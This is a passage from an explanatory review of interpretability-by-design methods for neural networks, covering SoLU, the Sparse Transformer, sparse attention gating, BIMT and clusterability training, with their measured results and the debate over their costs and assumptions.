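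| (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) | (0.026, 0.026, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

Someone looking at the neurons after SoLU would probably ignore the second signal, but the rest of the network receives it at the same strength as the first. The network can therefore keep features in superposition by storing them in small activations, which normalisation scales back up when no large ones are present.

Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand of the neuron's activations by whether they were related to those words. After normalisation, the weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated. He sorted them informally and without blinding, but thought the effect was too striking to result from bias. The group concluded that SoLU probably makes some features easier to find while hiding others, and that it could lead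 researchers to believe wrongly that they had understood everything.

The interpretability test could not detect this problem because it used only strong activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the measure, since a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore evidence about what neurons respond to most strongly, but it is not evidence that each neuron has a single role.

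### The Sparse Transformer

A hard limit closes the loophole, because rescaling cannot turn a zero into anything else. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, impose one in every MLP:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\bigr)$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $V_{\text{out}}$ is the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream when active. The layer's output is therefore a sum of $K$ vectors, and we can list the neurons they came from. Gao and colleagues use a similar rule in their weight-sparse models but keep a quarter of the activations, while the main Sparse Transformer keeps about one in a thousand.

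Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small networks on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each network has five layers, 256 residual channels and eight attention heads per layer. The networks cover every combination of seven widths and five settings of $K$. The width $M$ is the number of neurons per residual channel and ranges from 1 to 64, which gives between 256 and 16,384 neurons in each layer. $K$ is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. All 35 networks received the same data in the same order.

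Dead neurons are a particular risk with this rule. A neuron that never makes the top $K$ has no effect on the output, so training does not change it. Every 1,000 steps, the procedure gives new random weights to any neuron that is active on fewer than 5 in a million tokens. Even so, 22.9% of neurons were dead in the widest network with $K = 8$. Korznikov and colleagues therefore chose $M = 32$ and $K = 8$ for their main model. It has 8,192 neurons per layer, and 3.5% of them are dead.

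They measured interpretability with an automated test on 100 random neurons from each model. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, read the passages that activated a neuron most strongly and described what they had in common. Using only this description, it then predicted whether the neuron was active on each of 20 new examples, half of which activated it. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
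|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, $K = 8$ | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model's neurons are easier to describe than those of the equal-loss model, a dense model that predicts text equally well. But this doesn't show that sparsity is the reason, because the sparse model also has eight times as many neurons. If polysemanticity comes from a shortage of neurons, adding more might be enough to fix it. The equal-width model tests this because it has as many neurons as the sparse model but no limit on how many can be active. It scores 0.06 higher than the equal-loss model, and the sparse model scores another 0.20 above that, so most of the improvement comes from the limit.

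Part of the gap in accuracy may come from how rarely the sparse neurons are active. A neuron in the main model is active on about one token in a thousand on average, so most text that does not activate it will have nothing to do with its description. If a dense neuron is active on a large share of tokens, it is harder to tell text that activates it from text that does not. Responding only to a narrow range of text is part of what makes a neuron's role easy to state, so this is not just a flaw in the test. But the gap does not measure only how many unrelated concepts each neuron mixes.

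Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. One responds to loud noises, another to the lesson at the end of a story, and another to the word "from" in phrases such as "tired from playing". These descriptions fit best when the neurons are strongly active. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the colon or dash in sentences like "she saw something strange: a lit fire". At about a tenth of its peak, it also responds to "it" in a sentence about how foolish it was to throw a telephone away. The hard limit prevents normalisation from restoring signals that were set to zero, but the few neurons that remain active can still have weaker responses that fit their descriptions less well.

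The network can also be used to test the tools that researchers use on dense models. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one of its MLPs and compared the directions it learned with the vectors that the neurons actually add to that output. The autoencoder had the right number of entries and the right number active at once, so it could in principle have recovered those vectors exactly. But the average cosine similarity between each true vector and the closest learned one was only 0.465, where 1 would be a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709. This supports building sparsity in during training, because extracting sparse parts afterwards can give the wrong ones even when the network does consist of sparse parts.

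### From "hungry" to "eat"

Neurons with clear roles are more useful if a few of them can explain a prediction. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". The main model gives "eat" a 98% probability of coming next.

They ranked neurons by how much each affects this probability, then searched for a small set that could produce the prediction. They measured each set in two ways:

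$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}}{P_{\text{full}}}, \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{full}}$ is the probability of "eat" in the intact model, $P_{\text{circuit}}$ is the probability with every neuron outside the circuit set to zero, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is the probability with only the circuit's neurons set to zero. A perfect circuit would have $F = 1$ and $C = 0$. Korznikov and colleagues call $F$ faithfulness, though it measures only whether the circuit is sufficient.

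Eleven neurons were enough to reach an $F$ of 0.956, which corresponds to a probability of about 94% for "eat". Setting these eleven to zero reduced the probability to about 19%, while setting eleven random neurons to zero made almost no difference.

The circuit starts with neurons in the first layer that respond to the tokens "for", "something" and "to". Other neurons in the first two layers represent a hungry character and the presence of a named character in the sentence. Neurons in the last three layers then make verbs more likely, especially "eat". The circuit amounts to a rule that predicts a verb about consuming food if a hungry character is looking for something to do.

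Korznikov and colleagues tested this interpretation by setting the hunger neuron to a large negative value. The probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply, while those of unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" rose. We would expect this if later layers use the neuron to determine the kind of verb. This result is better evidence for the neuron's role than the circuit's size is, because the search that found the circuit did not depend on how the probabilities of other verbs would change.

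Most of the reduction from 40,960 neurons to eleven came from the limit on active neurons. The limit allows eight active neurons in each of five layers, so at most 40 can be active at each token. The prompt has ten words, so if each is one token, at most 400 neurons can be active across the prompt. The search then reduced the number by a factor of at most about 36, which is still useful.

The result holds for most of the other prompts that Korznikov and colleagues tried. They chose 15 more in the style of TinyStories, all ones where the model gave the expected word a probability of at least 80%. For 14 of these, a circuit of 50 neurons or fewer reached an $F$ of 0.95. The median was 12 neurons, but the circuit for "door" in "She put on her shoes and ran out the door" had 49.

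The circuits were less consistently necessary. After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to predict "mirror" with 96% of the original probability. But without them, the model still gives "mirror" 90% of the original probability. Korznikov and colleagues take this to mean that other pathways support the same prediction. An explanation based on those three neurons would describe only one of the ways the model can reach the answer.

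Each of these circuits also explains only one prompt, whereas each of Gao and colleagues' circuits covers every prompt in a task. Other sentences about hunger might use different neurons, so a Sparse Transformer might need more than the median of 12 neurons to predict what hungry characters do in general.

### How much wider the network must be

Limiting active neurons makes predictions worse, but adding neurons makes them better. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss $L$ to all 35 networks:

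$$L = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

According to this formula, reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by $8^{0.015}$, or about 1.03. To cancel this out, the width has to grow by a factor $r$ for which $r^{0.038} = 8^{0.015}$. This gives

$$r = 8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$$

So a network with an eighth as many active neurons needs to be about 2.3 times as wide to predict equally well. Given the confidence intervals for the two exponents, this factor could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 3.0.

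This seemingly small increase in width comes from a formula that is only a rough guide. It predicts a loss of about 1.44 for the main model, whose actual loss is 1.466. The difference is more than half the size of the 3% effect that the extra width is supposed to cancel. Going from no limit at all to $K = 8$ also takes a larger increase in width, since the dense model with the same loss as the main model is only an eighth as wide. All 35 networks learned from simple stories, so the exponents could be quite different for models that have to represent abstract reasoning or facts about the world, which Korznikov and colleagues say is beyond networks of this size.

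Extra width requires more compute as well as more memory, because the network has to calculate all 8,192 activations to find the eight largest. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) avoids this with a small gating network that chooses which neurons to run. The gating network produces two lists of scores, and each neuron corresponds to a pair of entries, one from each list, so two lists of 1,000 scores are enough to choose among a million neurons. The layer runs several such selections in parallel, each picking eight neurons.

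Schug's neurons do not have a non-linear function of their own. If $g_i$ is the weight that the gating network gives to neuron $i$, each selection computes

$$\sum_{i\,:\,g_i \neq 0} g_i\, w_i^{\text{out}} \bigl(w_i^{\text{in}} \cdot z\bigr)$$

where $z$ is the input to the layer. Once the gating network has fixed the weights, everything else is linear, so standard linear algebra can describe what the layer does to that token. Adding a non-linear function made the model worse.

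Schug trained models of up to 4 billion parameters and compared them with dense models and mixtures of experts that used the same amount of compute. The new layer was competitive at each of four compute budgets. This is good evidence that, at least at these scales, a model with few active neurons need not use more compute to reach the same quality.

The evidence on interpretability is weaker. Schug trained a four-layer model on TinyStories and looked for tokens that used similar sets of neurons. The closest matches for "dog" included other animals and those for "Max" included other names, but those for "wore" had no obvious connection to it. So related words often share neurons, but the comparison is between whole sets of neurons and does not show that any single neuron has a role we could describe.

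### Penalising overlap directly

Limiting the number of active neurons reduces superposition only indirectly, so some researchers penalise overlap between features instead. In *Superposition Without Interference*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter language model on maths problems with a penalty based on the squared dot products between feature directions. The penalty is small when the directions are nearly at right angles to each other. Without it, they did not end up nearly at right angles. Increasing the penalty reduced the overlap steadily without significantly changing accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

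Such a penalty can reduce interference, but it cannot eliminate superposition if there are more features than dimensions. In Shi and colleagues' example of three features in two dimensions, the squared dot products add up to 0.75. This is the smallest total possible for three arrows of length 1, so the penalty would leave the arrows where they are.

Making neurons less correlated may not give them clearer meanings. *Training for Interpretability*, an informal essay, reports experiments on a six-layer model trained on TinyStories. One penalty made the activations of different neurons about 40% less correlated but increased polysemanticity by about 15%, as measured by how evenly each neuron's activity was spread over different kinds of context. Uncorrelated neurons can still mix features. If one neuron stores the sum of two independent features and another stores their difference, the neurons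 are uncorrelated when the features have equal variance, but each responds to both features.

Keeping only the top 10% of neurons worked better than penalizing the total size of the activations. It reduced polysemanticity by about 30% and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only from 19.8 to 20.5, but about 35% of the neurons were dead. The penalty reduced polysemanticity by 5% and raised perplexity by 3 points. These were small tests, with only two or three settings for each method, so the exact figures do not mean much. But the overall pattern fits the Sparse Transformer results, in which a hard limit on active neurons also made a large difference.

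### What the limit leaves free

Limiting the number of active neurons leaves the connections dense, so every neuron in the Sparse Transformer reads from and writes to all 256 residual channels. Even if we ignore attention and normalisation, the direct effect of one neuron on a later one is a sum of 256 products. The links in the "eat" circuit therefore represent effects that Korznikov and colleagues measured, not individual weights.

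Limiting how many neurons fire also does not give the residual stream meaningful axes, because one can still rotate the stream, as in a dense model, without changing which neurons are active.

The larger gap is that the circuits leave out attention. The Sparse Transformer has 40 attention heads and does not limit how many positions each can draw on. Its circuits consist only of MLP neurons, so when all but the eleven neurons that predict "eat" are set to zero, every head keeps running. "Hungry" is the third word of the prompt and the prediction comes after the tenth, so at least one head must carry information about hunger forward, but the circuit does not identify which.

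Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that dozens of attention components can affect a single link between two features in ordinary models. This may make it hard to find the right heads and explain how one feature leads to another, even if every feature is clear.

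## Sparse attention, local wiring and separate modules

An ordinary attention head links each token to every token before it. Draye and colleagues found a way to switch off almost all of these links in existing pretrained models. Two related constraints apply to the connections between neurons. One penalises long connections, and the other penalises connections between modules.

### Switching off attention links

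Softmax gives every earlier token a weight above zero, so a simple penalty on attention weights would leave many small ones that still carry information. Draye and colleagues instead put a gate on each link. The gate $A_{ij}$ between the query $q_i$ at one position and the key $k_j$ at another is 1 (open) with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$ and 0 (shut) otherwise. Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The head then outputs

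$$\bigl[A \odot \mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\bigr]\,V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the length of a key, and $\odot$ multiplies each softmax weight by its gate. Suppose softmax gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first gate is open. The head passes on 0.7 times the first value and nothing from the other two.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the usual prediction loss below a target $\tau$:

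$$\min \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} \le \tau$$

To enforce the target, Draye and colleagues add $\lambda(\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \tau)$ to the count and adjust $\lambda$ during training. $\lambda$ rises when the loss is above the target, which gives accurate prediction more weight, and falls when the loss is below it, which leads training to shut more gates. This method doesn't require choosing in advance how many links each token may keep. A TopK rule would give every token the same number, and for GPT-2 even one link per token is far more than the sparse model ends up using in each head.

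Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and to OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion. They allowed the loss to rise from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo kept 0.44%. On the 64-token texts used for GPT-2, a head has 2,080 possible links if each token can attend to itself and everything before it, so 0.22% is about five links. Training on one GPU took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo.

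OLMo also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. In a preliminary test on longer texts, a sparse version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 found a hidden piece of information 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a dense version.

### Smaller circuits, but not the original ones

To find circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked attention heads by how much each one affected the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. They kept the smallest number of top-ranked heads that preserved 90% of this preference, and did the same for individual links. On a task where GPT-2 continues a repeated string of letters, the sparse version needed 9 heads, compared with 61 for the original.

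Other tasks included naming the person who receives the ball in "Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to". Across these tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. Part of the reduction in links is expected, since the sparse models already have over 200 times fewer open links. The reduction in heads is smaller but more informative, because the penalty does not count heads.

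Sparse attention also makes it easier to explain how one feature leads to another. Draye and colleagues trained transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and examined which heads connect the resulting features. For the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', five heads in the sparse-attention model carry 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. The Sparse Transformer's "eat" circuit lacks this kind of information, although the features here come from the transcoders and not from the model's own neurons.

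However, a shut gate does not completely isolate two tokens, because the softmax still includes every earlier token. A high score at a token whose gate is shut therefore reduces the weights on the open links. Draye and colleagues treat the softmax weights as fixed when they measure one feature's influence on another, so their measurements omit this effect.

These results show that, at least for attention, a constraint can make circuits smaller even when it is added after training has started. But the constraint also changed which heads and links the circuits use, beyond removing unnecessary ones. Draye and colleagues found that the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 overlapped by 40–50%. Individual links overlapped by only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. A circuit from the sparse model is therefore weak evidence about how the original model does the task,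 though this matters less to someone who intends to use the sparse model itself.

It is not yet known whether imposing sparsity earlier in training would help. Draye and colleagues trained a tiny transformer with sparse attention from the start to add two-digit numbers. In its first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the two digits that it has to add. In the next layer, it attends to the carry only when there is one. A standard transformer trained on the same task spread the information across all positions. This shows that early sparsity can give a very clear algorithm, but they did not train one language model with sparsity from the start and another with sparsity added later to see which has simpler circuits.

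### Making long connections expensive

Neurons in a brain pay for long connections with energy and space. Neurons in an artificial network have no location, so reordering a layer changes nothing. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT), which gives each neuron a position and charges for the length of its connections. Each layer is a row of neurons, and the loss is

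$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{weights}} d\,|w|, \qquad d = |x - x'| + y_*$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the horizontal positions of the two neurons, and $y_*$ is the gap between rows. (A similar term covers the biases.) In some of the experiments the rows are 2 units wide and 0.1 apart, so a weight that crosses the whole row costs about 21 times as much as an equal weight that goes straight to the next row. If the rows had no width, every connection would cost the same and only the ordinary penalty on the sum of absolute weights (the L1 penalty) would remain. BIMT therefore encourages few connections as well as short ones.

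Small updates to the weights may not be enough to shorten the wiring. If a useful neuron is at the wrong end of its row, training would have to create a replacement at the other end while weakening the original. BIMT avoids this by periodically swapping neurons within a row when that shortens the wiring overall. Each neuron keeps its connections when it moves, so the swap doesn't change the function the network computes.

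Liu and colleagues show how this works on a network that has to compute two formulas from four inputs:

$$y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4), \qquad y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3$$

The formulas have no inputs in common, so any connection between the two calculations adds to the cost without improving the predictions. After training, the network consists of two separate halves, one for each formula. Someone who knew nothing about the formulas could see from the wiring that the outputs are independent. The halves are also small enough to write down. For example, the network approximates $x^2$ as

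$$-1.33x + 1.84\,s(1.53x), \qquad s(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

This gives 0.98 at $x = 1$ and 0.83 at $x = -1$, where the right answer is 1 in both cases.

A network that adds numbers modulo 59 is harder to explain. It receives two numbers from 0 to 58 and subtracts 59 if their sum is 59 or more, so 40 + 30 gives 11. After training with BIMT, it has three separate modules. Two of them represent the 59 numbers as points on a circle, which suits the task because angles also wrap around when you add them. The intact network is always right, but removing any one module reduces its accuracy to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module.

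Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but it seems more likely that the output layer adds up partial evidence from each module. If each module could usually find the answer by itself, the other two should still agree on it when one is removed. It is easy to see that there are three modules, but not what each contributes.

They tried the method on eight tasks in all:

| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
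|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Three formulas with shared terms | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| A formula that needs an intermediate result | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Separating two crescents of points | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 59 | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Combining permutations of four objects | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Inferring a slope from an example | Loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
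| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Accuracy hardly changes, but the loss on one of the formulas is about eleven times higher. The losses are still small in absolute terms, so this would matter mainly for tasks that need precise answers.

Only the slope task uses a transformer, which has two layers with one attention head each. The model is given one example of $x$ and $y = wx$ and must then predict $y$ for a new $x$, which requires computing $w$. Liu and colleagues found several neurons whose activations were related to $w$. None determined $w$ alone, but pairs of neurons encoded it non-linearly. So even a very small network with short, sparse wiring can spread one quantity over several neurons.

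Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how much each ingredient of BIMT contributes. He trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and searched them for circuits that detect circles (as in an 8 but not a 3) or straight lines. He then measured how far each circuit's output scores were from those of the full network:

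| Training | Circles | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 |
| L1 penalty only | 2.34 | 1.38 |
| L1 penalty, with longer connections costing more | 1.80 | 1.47 |
| Full BIMT, with swaps | 1.27 | 1.33 |

Most of the improvement comes from the L1 penalty, which does not depend on the neurons' positions. Adding positions and swaps helped further with circles but made no clear difference for straight lines, where the confidence intervals overlap. The circuit search was only about 2% faster than in the dense network, and swapping raised training memory by almost half. Nainani warns that the neurons in a well-separated module could still be polysemantic, in which case finding the module would not explain it.

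### Training a layer to split into modules

Instead of letting modules emerge from the wiring costs, one can choose the modules in advance and discourage connections between them. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, did this with what they called an "enmeshment loss". A revised and expanded version, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), defines the clusterability of a weight matrix $W$ as

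$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same module}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

and trains the network on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \lambda C$. Suppose four input neurons and four output neurons form two equal modules. There are then eight weights inside the modules and eight between them. If each inside weight is 3 and each weight between modules is 1, $C$ is 72/80, or 0.9. A value of 1 means that the modules are completely separate, while $k$ equal modules chosen at random would score about $1/k$.

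Networks do not score highly without this penalty. Golechha and colleagues divided an ordinary image classifier into two modules, and the best division they found scored about 0.6, where chance is 0.5. With the penalty, the 2024 networks scored 0.99 and performed about as well as before. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) also reported that networks can become more clusterable with little loss of accuracy.

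Modular training also made the circuits smaller. Golechha and colleagues pruned a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, to find a circuit for each category. The circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61% more parameters than those in the modular one. By the researchers' count, the penalised connections are only 0.37% of the network's parameters, so removing them cannot explain most of the difference, and the rest of the network must have changed too.

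### Separate does not mean understandable

In 2024, Golechha and colleagues also reported that the modules specialised in different categories of image. They tested this by running the network with only one module switched on, to see which categories it could recognise alone, and then with only that module switched off. One module, for example, was sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks.

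The 2025 version adds a comparison in which Golechha and colleagues divided the neurons of an ordinary network into arbitrary groups and ran the same test. These groups specialised just as much, so modular training had not caused the specialisation. Golechha and colleagues dropped their earlier claim and concluded that the modules did not bring the interpretability benefits they had expected.

The results were no better for language models. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on chemistry questions from several categories. Its modules hardly specialised by category, and the modular version performed worse than the ordinary one. On about 80% of the samples tested with GPT-2, no single module could make the right prediction alone. Even if the modules in one layer do not exchange information, the model still needs several of them for most predictions.

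A high clusterability score shows only that few strong weights connect the modules. This makes it easier to study each module in isolation, but a module with hundreds of neurons could be as tangled inside as an ordinary layer. Golechha and colleagues also calculate the score for one weight matrix at a time, so the next matrix can mix the modules' outputs unless its modules line up with the previous matrix's.

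In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues also distinguish how well a network's weights divide into clusters from how specialised those clusters are. Lange et al., in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, found that grouping neurons by how they respond to inputs gives quite different modules from grouping them by how they affect outputs. A module that handles one kind of input may therefore contribute to many kinds of output, and it is not obvious which grouping an explanation should use.

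### Language models with modules in 2026

The language-model results may have been disappointing because the modules consisted of the wrong units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looked for separate parts that handle syntax and meaning in language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On one measure of how selective these parts are, groups of single neurons scored 0.33, while groups of directions in a rotated space scored 0.85. So a model may have fairly separate modules that no grouping of its neurons would reveal.

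This would be a particular problem for Golechha and colleagues' method, which puts neighbouring neurons in the same module. This grouping is harmless in an untrained network because the neurons have no roles yet. The neurons in GPT-2 and Gemma already had roles, so the module boundaries could split groups that work together. Training a language model with modules from the start would avoid this.

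Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, come close to such a test with a model of 29 million parameters. They split the residual stream into one part that attention writes to and another that the MLPs write to, and they restrict how attention heads can mix information. Keeping the heads fully independent raised the loss by 8%. Letting them exchange information only through a single number for each pair of heads raised it by 2.5%. These figures suggest that a small model can be separated this way with a tolerable drop in performance, but they do not show whether people can explain what the separate parts do.

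*CORTEX* (2026) groups the parameters of a dense language model into modules according to how training on different subjects would change them. Some modules are shared and others specialise. The method reduced prediction error and produced modules that correspond to subjects. Knowing which subject a module deals with helps locate the relevant part of a model, but it explains the model in much less detail than a circuit does.

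Mixtures of experts are the most common modular language models, but developers usually build them for efficiency. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that training normally rewards spreading work evenly across the experts, not giving each one a meaningful role. Some newer designs are meant to make the experts easier to interpret, for example by limiting how many neurons are active inside each one.

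### What each constraint simplifies

| Constraint | What becomes simpler | What stays complicated | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Which tokens exchange information, and through which heads | The MLPs, and the content of each message | 7 billion parameters |
| BIMT | The wiring diagram | Quantities spread over several neurons | Two-layer transformer and small MLPs |
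| Clusterability loss | Which neurons in a layer can affect each other directly | The inside of each module, and how modules combine | 1 billion parameters |

Sparse attention has the strongest evidence of the three, because it made circuits smaller in language models with little loss of performance. But a remaining attention link can still carry a vector that mixes many features, so we can know that information moved from one token to another without knowing what it was. Draye and colleagues suggest combining sparse attention with sparse weights or with training that limits superposition, which could make those vectors easier to interpret.

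## The case against imposing simplicity during training

Combining several constraints, as Draye and colleagues suggest, would also combine their drawbacks. Gao and colleagues estimate that a model with sparse weights alone needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of equal capability. Critics also object that a constraint may force the network to use categories that do not fit its subject matter, and that researchers can instead train the network without constraints and look for simplicity in the explanation.

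### Why scattered zeros save so little

The graphics processors (GPUs) that train most networks cannot easily skip multiplications by zero, even though these contribute nothing to the result and make up about 99.9% of the multiplications in a network where only 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. GPUs owe much of their speed to units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, for example 16 by 16. Such a unit carries out every multiplication in the block, including those by zero, so the GPU saves time only if it can skip the whole block.

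Suppose one weight in a thousand is non-zero, and the non-zero weights are scattered at random. A 16-by-16 block has 256 weights, and the chance that all of them are zero is $0.999^{256}$, or about 77%. Skipping those blocks would reduce the computation by a factor of about four, not a thousand. GPU programs tend to divide matrices into larger tiles, often 128 by 128. At that size, fewer than one tile in ten million would be entirely zero, so skipping them would barely reduce the computation.

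The alternative is to store only the non-zero weights and their positions. This cuts the arithmetic a thousandfold, but the processor spends most of its time moving numbers to and from memory, which takes much longer than multiplying them. Dense multiplication makes up for this by using each number many times after loading it. Scattered weights allow much less reuse, because each one needs an input from one place in memory and adds its result to another. Some Nvidia GPUs support matrices in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this at most doubles the speed.

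Better hardware would not remove all of the extra computation. The training procedure of Gao and colleagues computes updates even for weights at zero, so each step takes about as much computation as it would for a dense model of the same total size. Adding neurons and channels improved their results, but doubling both roughly quadruples the computation per step. A procedure that checked the zero weights only occasionally could avoid some of this, but it might miss useful connections.

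### Whether a model far behind the frontier is worth having

The loss of efficiency matters because the models that most need explaining are the most capable. An interpretable model that is a hundred times less efficient may lack the abilities that people worry about, and a company that accepted this inefficiency in its main product would fall behind its competitors. Gao and colleagues largely accept this, which is why they aim for a fully interpretable model of moderate size.

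Leo Gao, the paper's first author, defended that aim on the discussion site LessWrong. He called the figure of 100 to 1,000 "quite pessimistic", because the team had focused on getting the method to work and had not tried hard to make it efficient. He doubts the method will ever be as efficient as frontier training, but thinks the gap could become much smaller. He also thinks a readable model would still be very valuable if it were a hundred times behind the frontier, a gap he equates with one generation of GPT. He compares this to aliens giving us an interpretable GPT-3 or GPT-4 without telling us how to build one.

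OpenAI used about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train GPT-3. At the current penalty, a weight-sparse equivalent would take between $3 \times 10^{25}$ and $3 \times 10^{26}$, which is within reach of the largest AI companies but few others. This assumes the penalty stays the same at larger scales and the larger model would still be readable. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, while Gao and colleagues already struggle to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. For now, readability seems a bigger obstacle than compute.

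People who want such a model disagree about its purpose. One commenter hoped it would show researchers how to build a model's main parts directly, which would make models cheaper to train and easier to control. Those parts might be a separate world model, planner and slot for goals, though the commenter thought this exact division was probably too much to hope for. In reply, leogao said that the same effort spent on ordinary capabilities research would improve efficiency far more. He wants to understand how models generalise, which he thinks requires a different level of explanation. The cost is easier to accept if the purpose is scientific, because researchers would need to train the model only once and would not have to serve it to millions of users.

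The efficiency argument is also much weaker against other constraints. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the number of active neurons to an eighth requires a network only about 2.3 times as wide.

### Guessing the right categories

The second objection comes from *Why not just train for interpretability*, a LessWrong post written as a dialogue. It came out at around the same time as the weight-sparse models, but its author says it is not a response to them. One character proposes giving networks an interpretable form from the start, such as a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions. The author replies that researchers tried this in the 2000s with random forests, which combine many decision trees. People could often find some interpretable structure in a random forest, but they could not just read off what its parts represented, and random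 forests performed poorly by today's standards.

One objection to imposing simplicity during training is that it involves guessing at a network's structure. On this view, the world has a preferred "ontology", a set of categories into which it divides fairly cleanly, and so does a network trained on it. Choosing an architecture without first discovering those categories is like drawing a map of New York City without looking at the city. If the map is wrong, changing a few streets without looking will not fix it.

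A second character suggests sparsity. The author agrees that the world has a lot of sparsity, but objects that this does not determine what to make sparse or how. A penalty on the sum of absolute values may not produce the right kind of sparsity, and the activations of a given architecture may not be the right thing to make sparse. Each of these details needs its own evidence, and the author does not think trial and error can supply it. A wrong guess produces a mess, from which researchers can learn that they have failed but not what the right categories are.

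A commenter on the post turned this into a dilemma about how strong the constraint should be. According to the commenter, deep learning works because networks are free to find their own categories, which people may not understand. A light constraint leaves the network almost as messy as before, while a heavy one cripples it by taking away that flexibility. The commenter's example is sparse weights, which are 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. The way out is to impose a form that matches the actual structure of the subject matter. This would steer training towards better solutions and make the network both more capable and easier to interpret.

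Another commenter, who had spent months making a DNA language model easier to interpret, gave examples of both good and bad guesses. DNA has two strands, and each one determines the other. When the commenter built this symmetry into the model, it trained far more quickly. But the commenter also expected to find one neuron for each of two well-known 22-base-pair patterns, CRP and FNR, and instead found a group of neurons that each responded to a single position in these patterns. The most useful tool was a table of how similar the model's activations were at every pair of positions, and using it doesn't require assuming sparsity.

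This only partly supports the post, though the commenter counts it as support. The constrained model had many neurons with clear meanings, and the commenter learned from them that the expected categories were wrong. But the constraint did not reveal the pattern that was obvious from the table of similarities.

### Getting there step by step

In the same discussion, leogao replied that progress does not require guessing everything correctly. Sparse autoencoders rely on one crude guess, that only a few features are active at a time. He argues that the features they find still seem closer to the right categories than single neurons are, whereas a useless guess should have produced only random sparse patterns. Sparse weights add a second guess, that each feature interacts with few others, and circuits that used to need a huge number of entangled features became simple. He suggests continuing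 to add constraints slowly and checking each time whether the model becomes easier or harder to understand.

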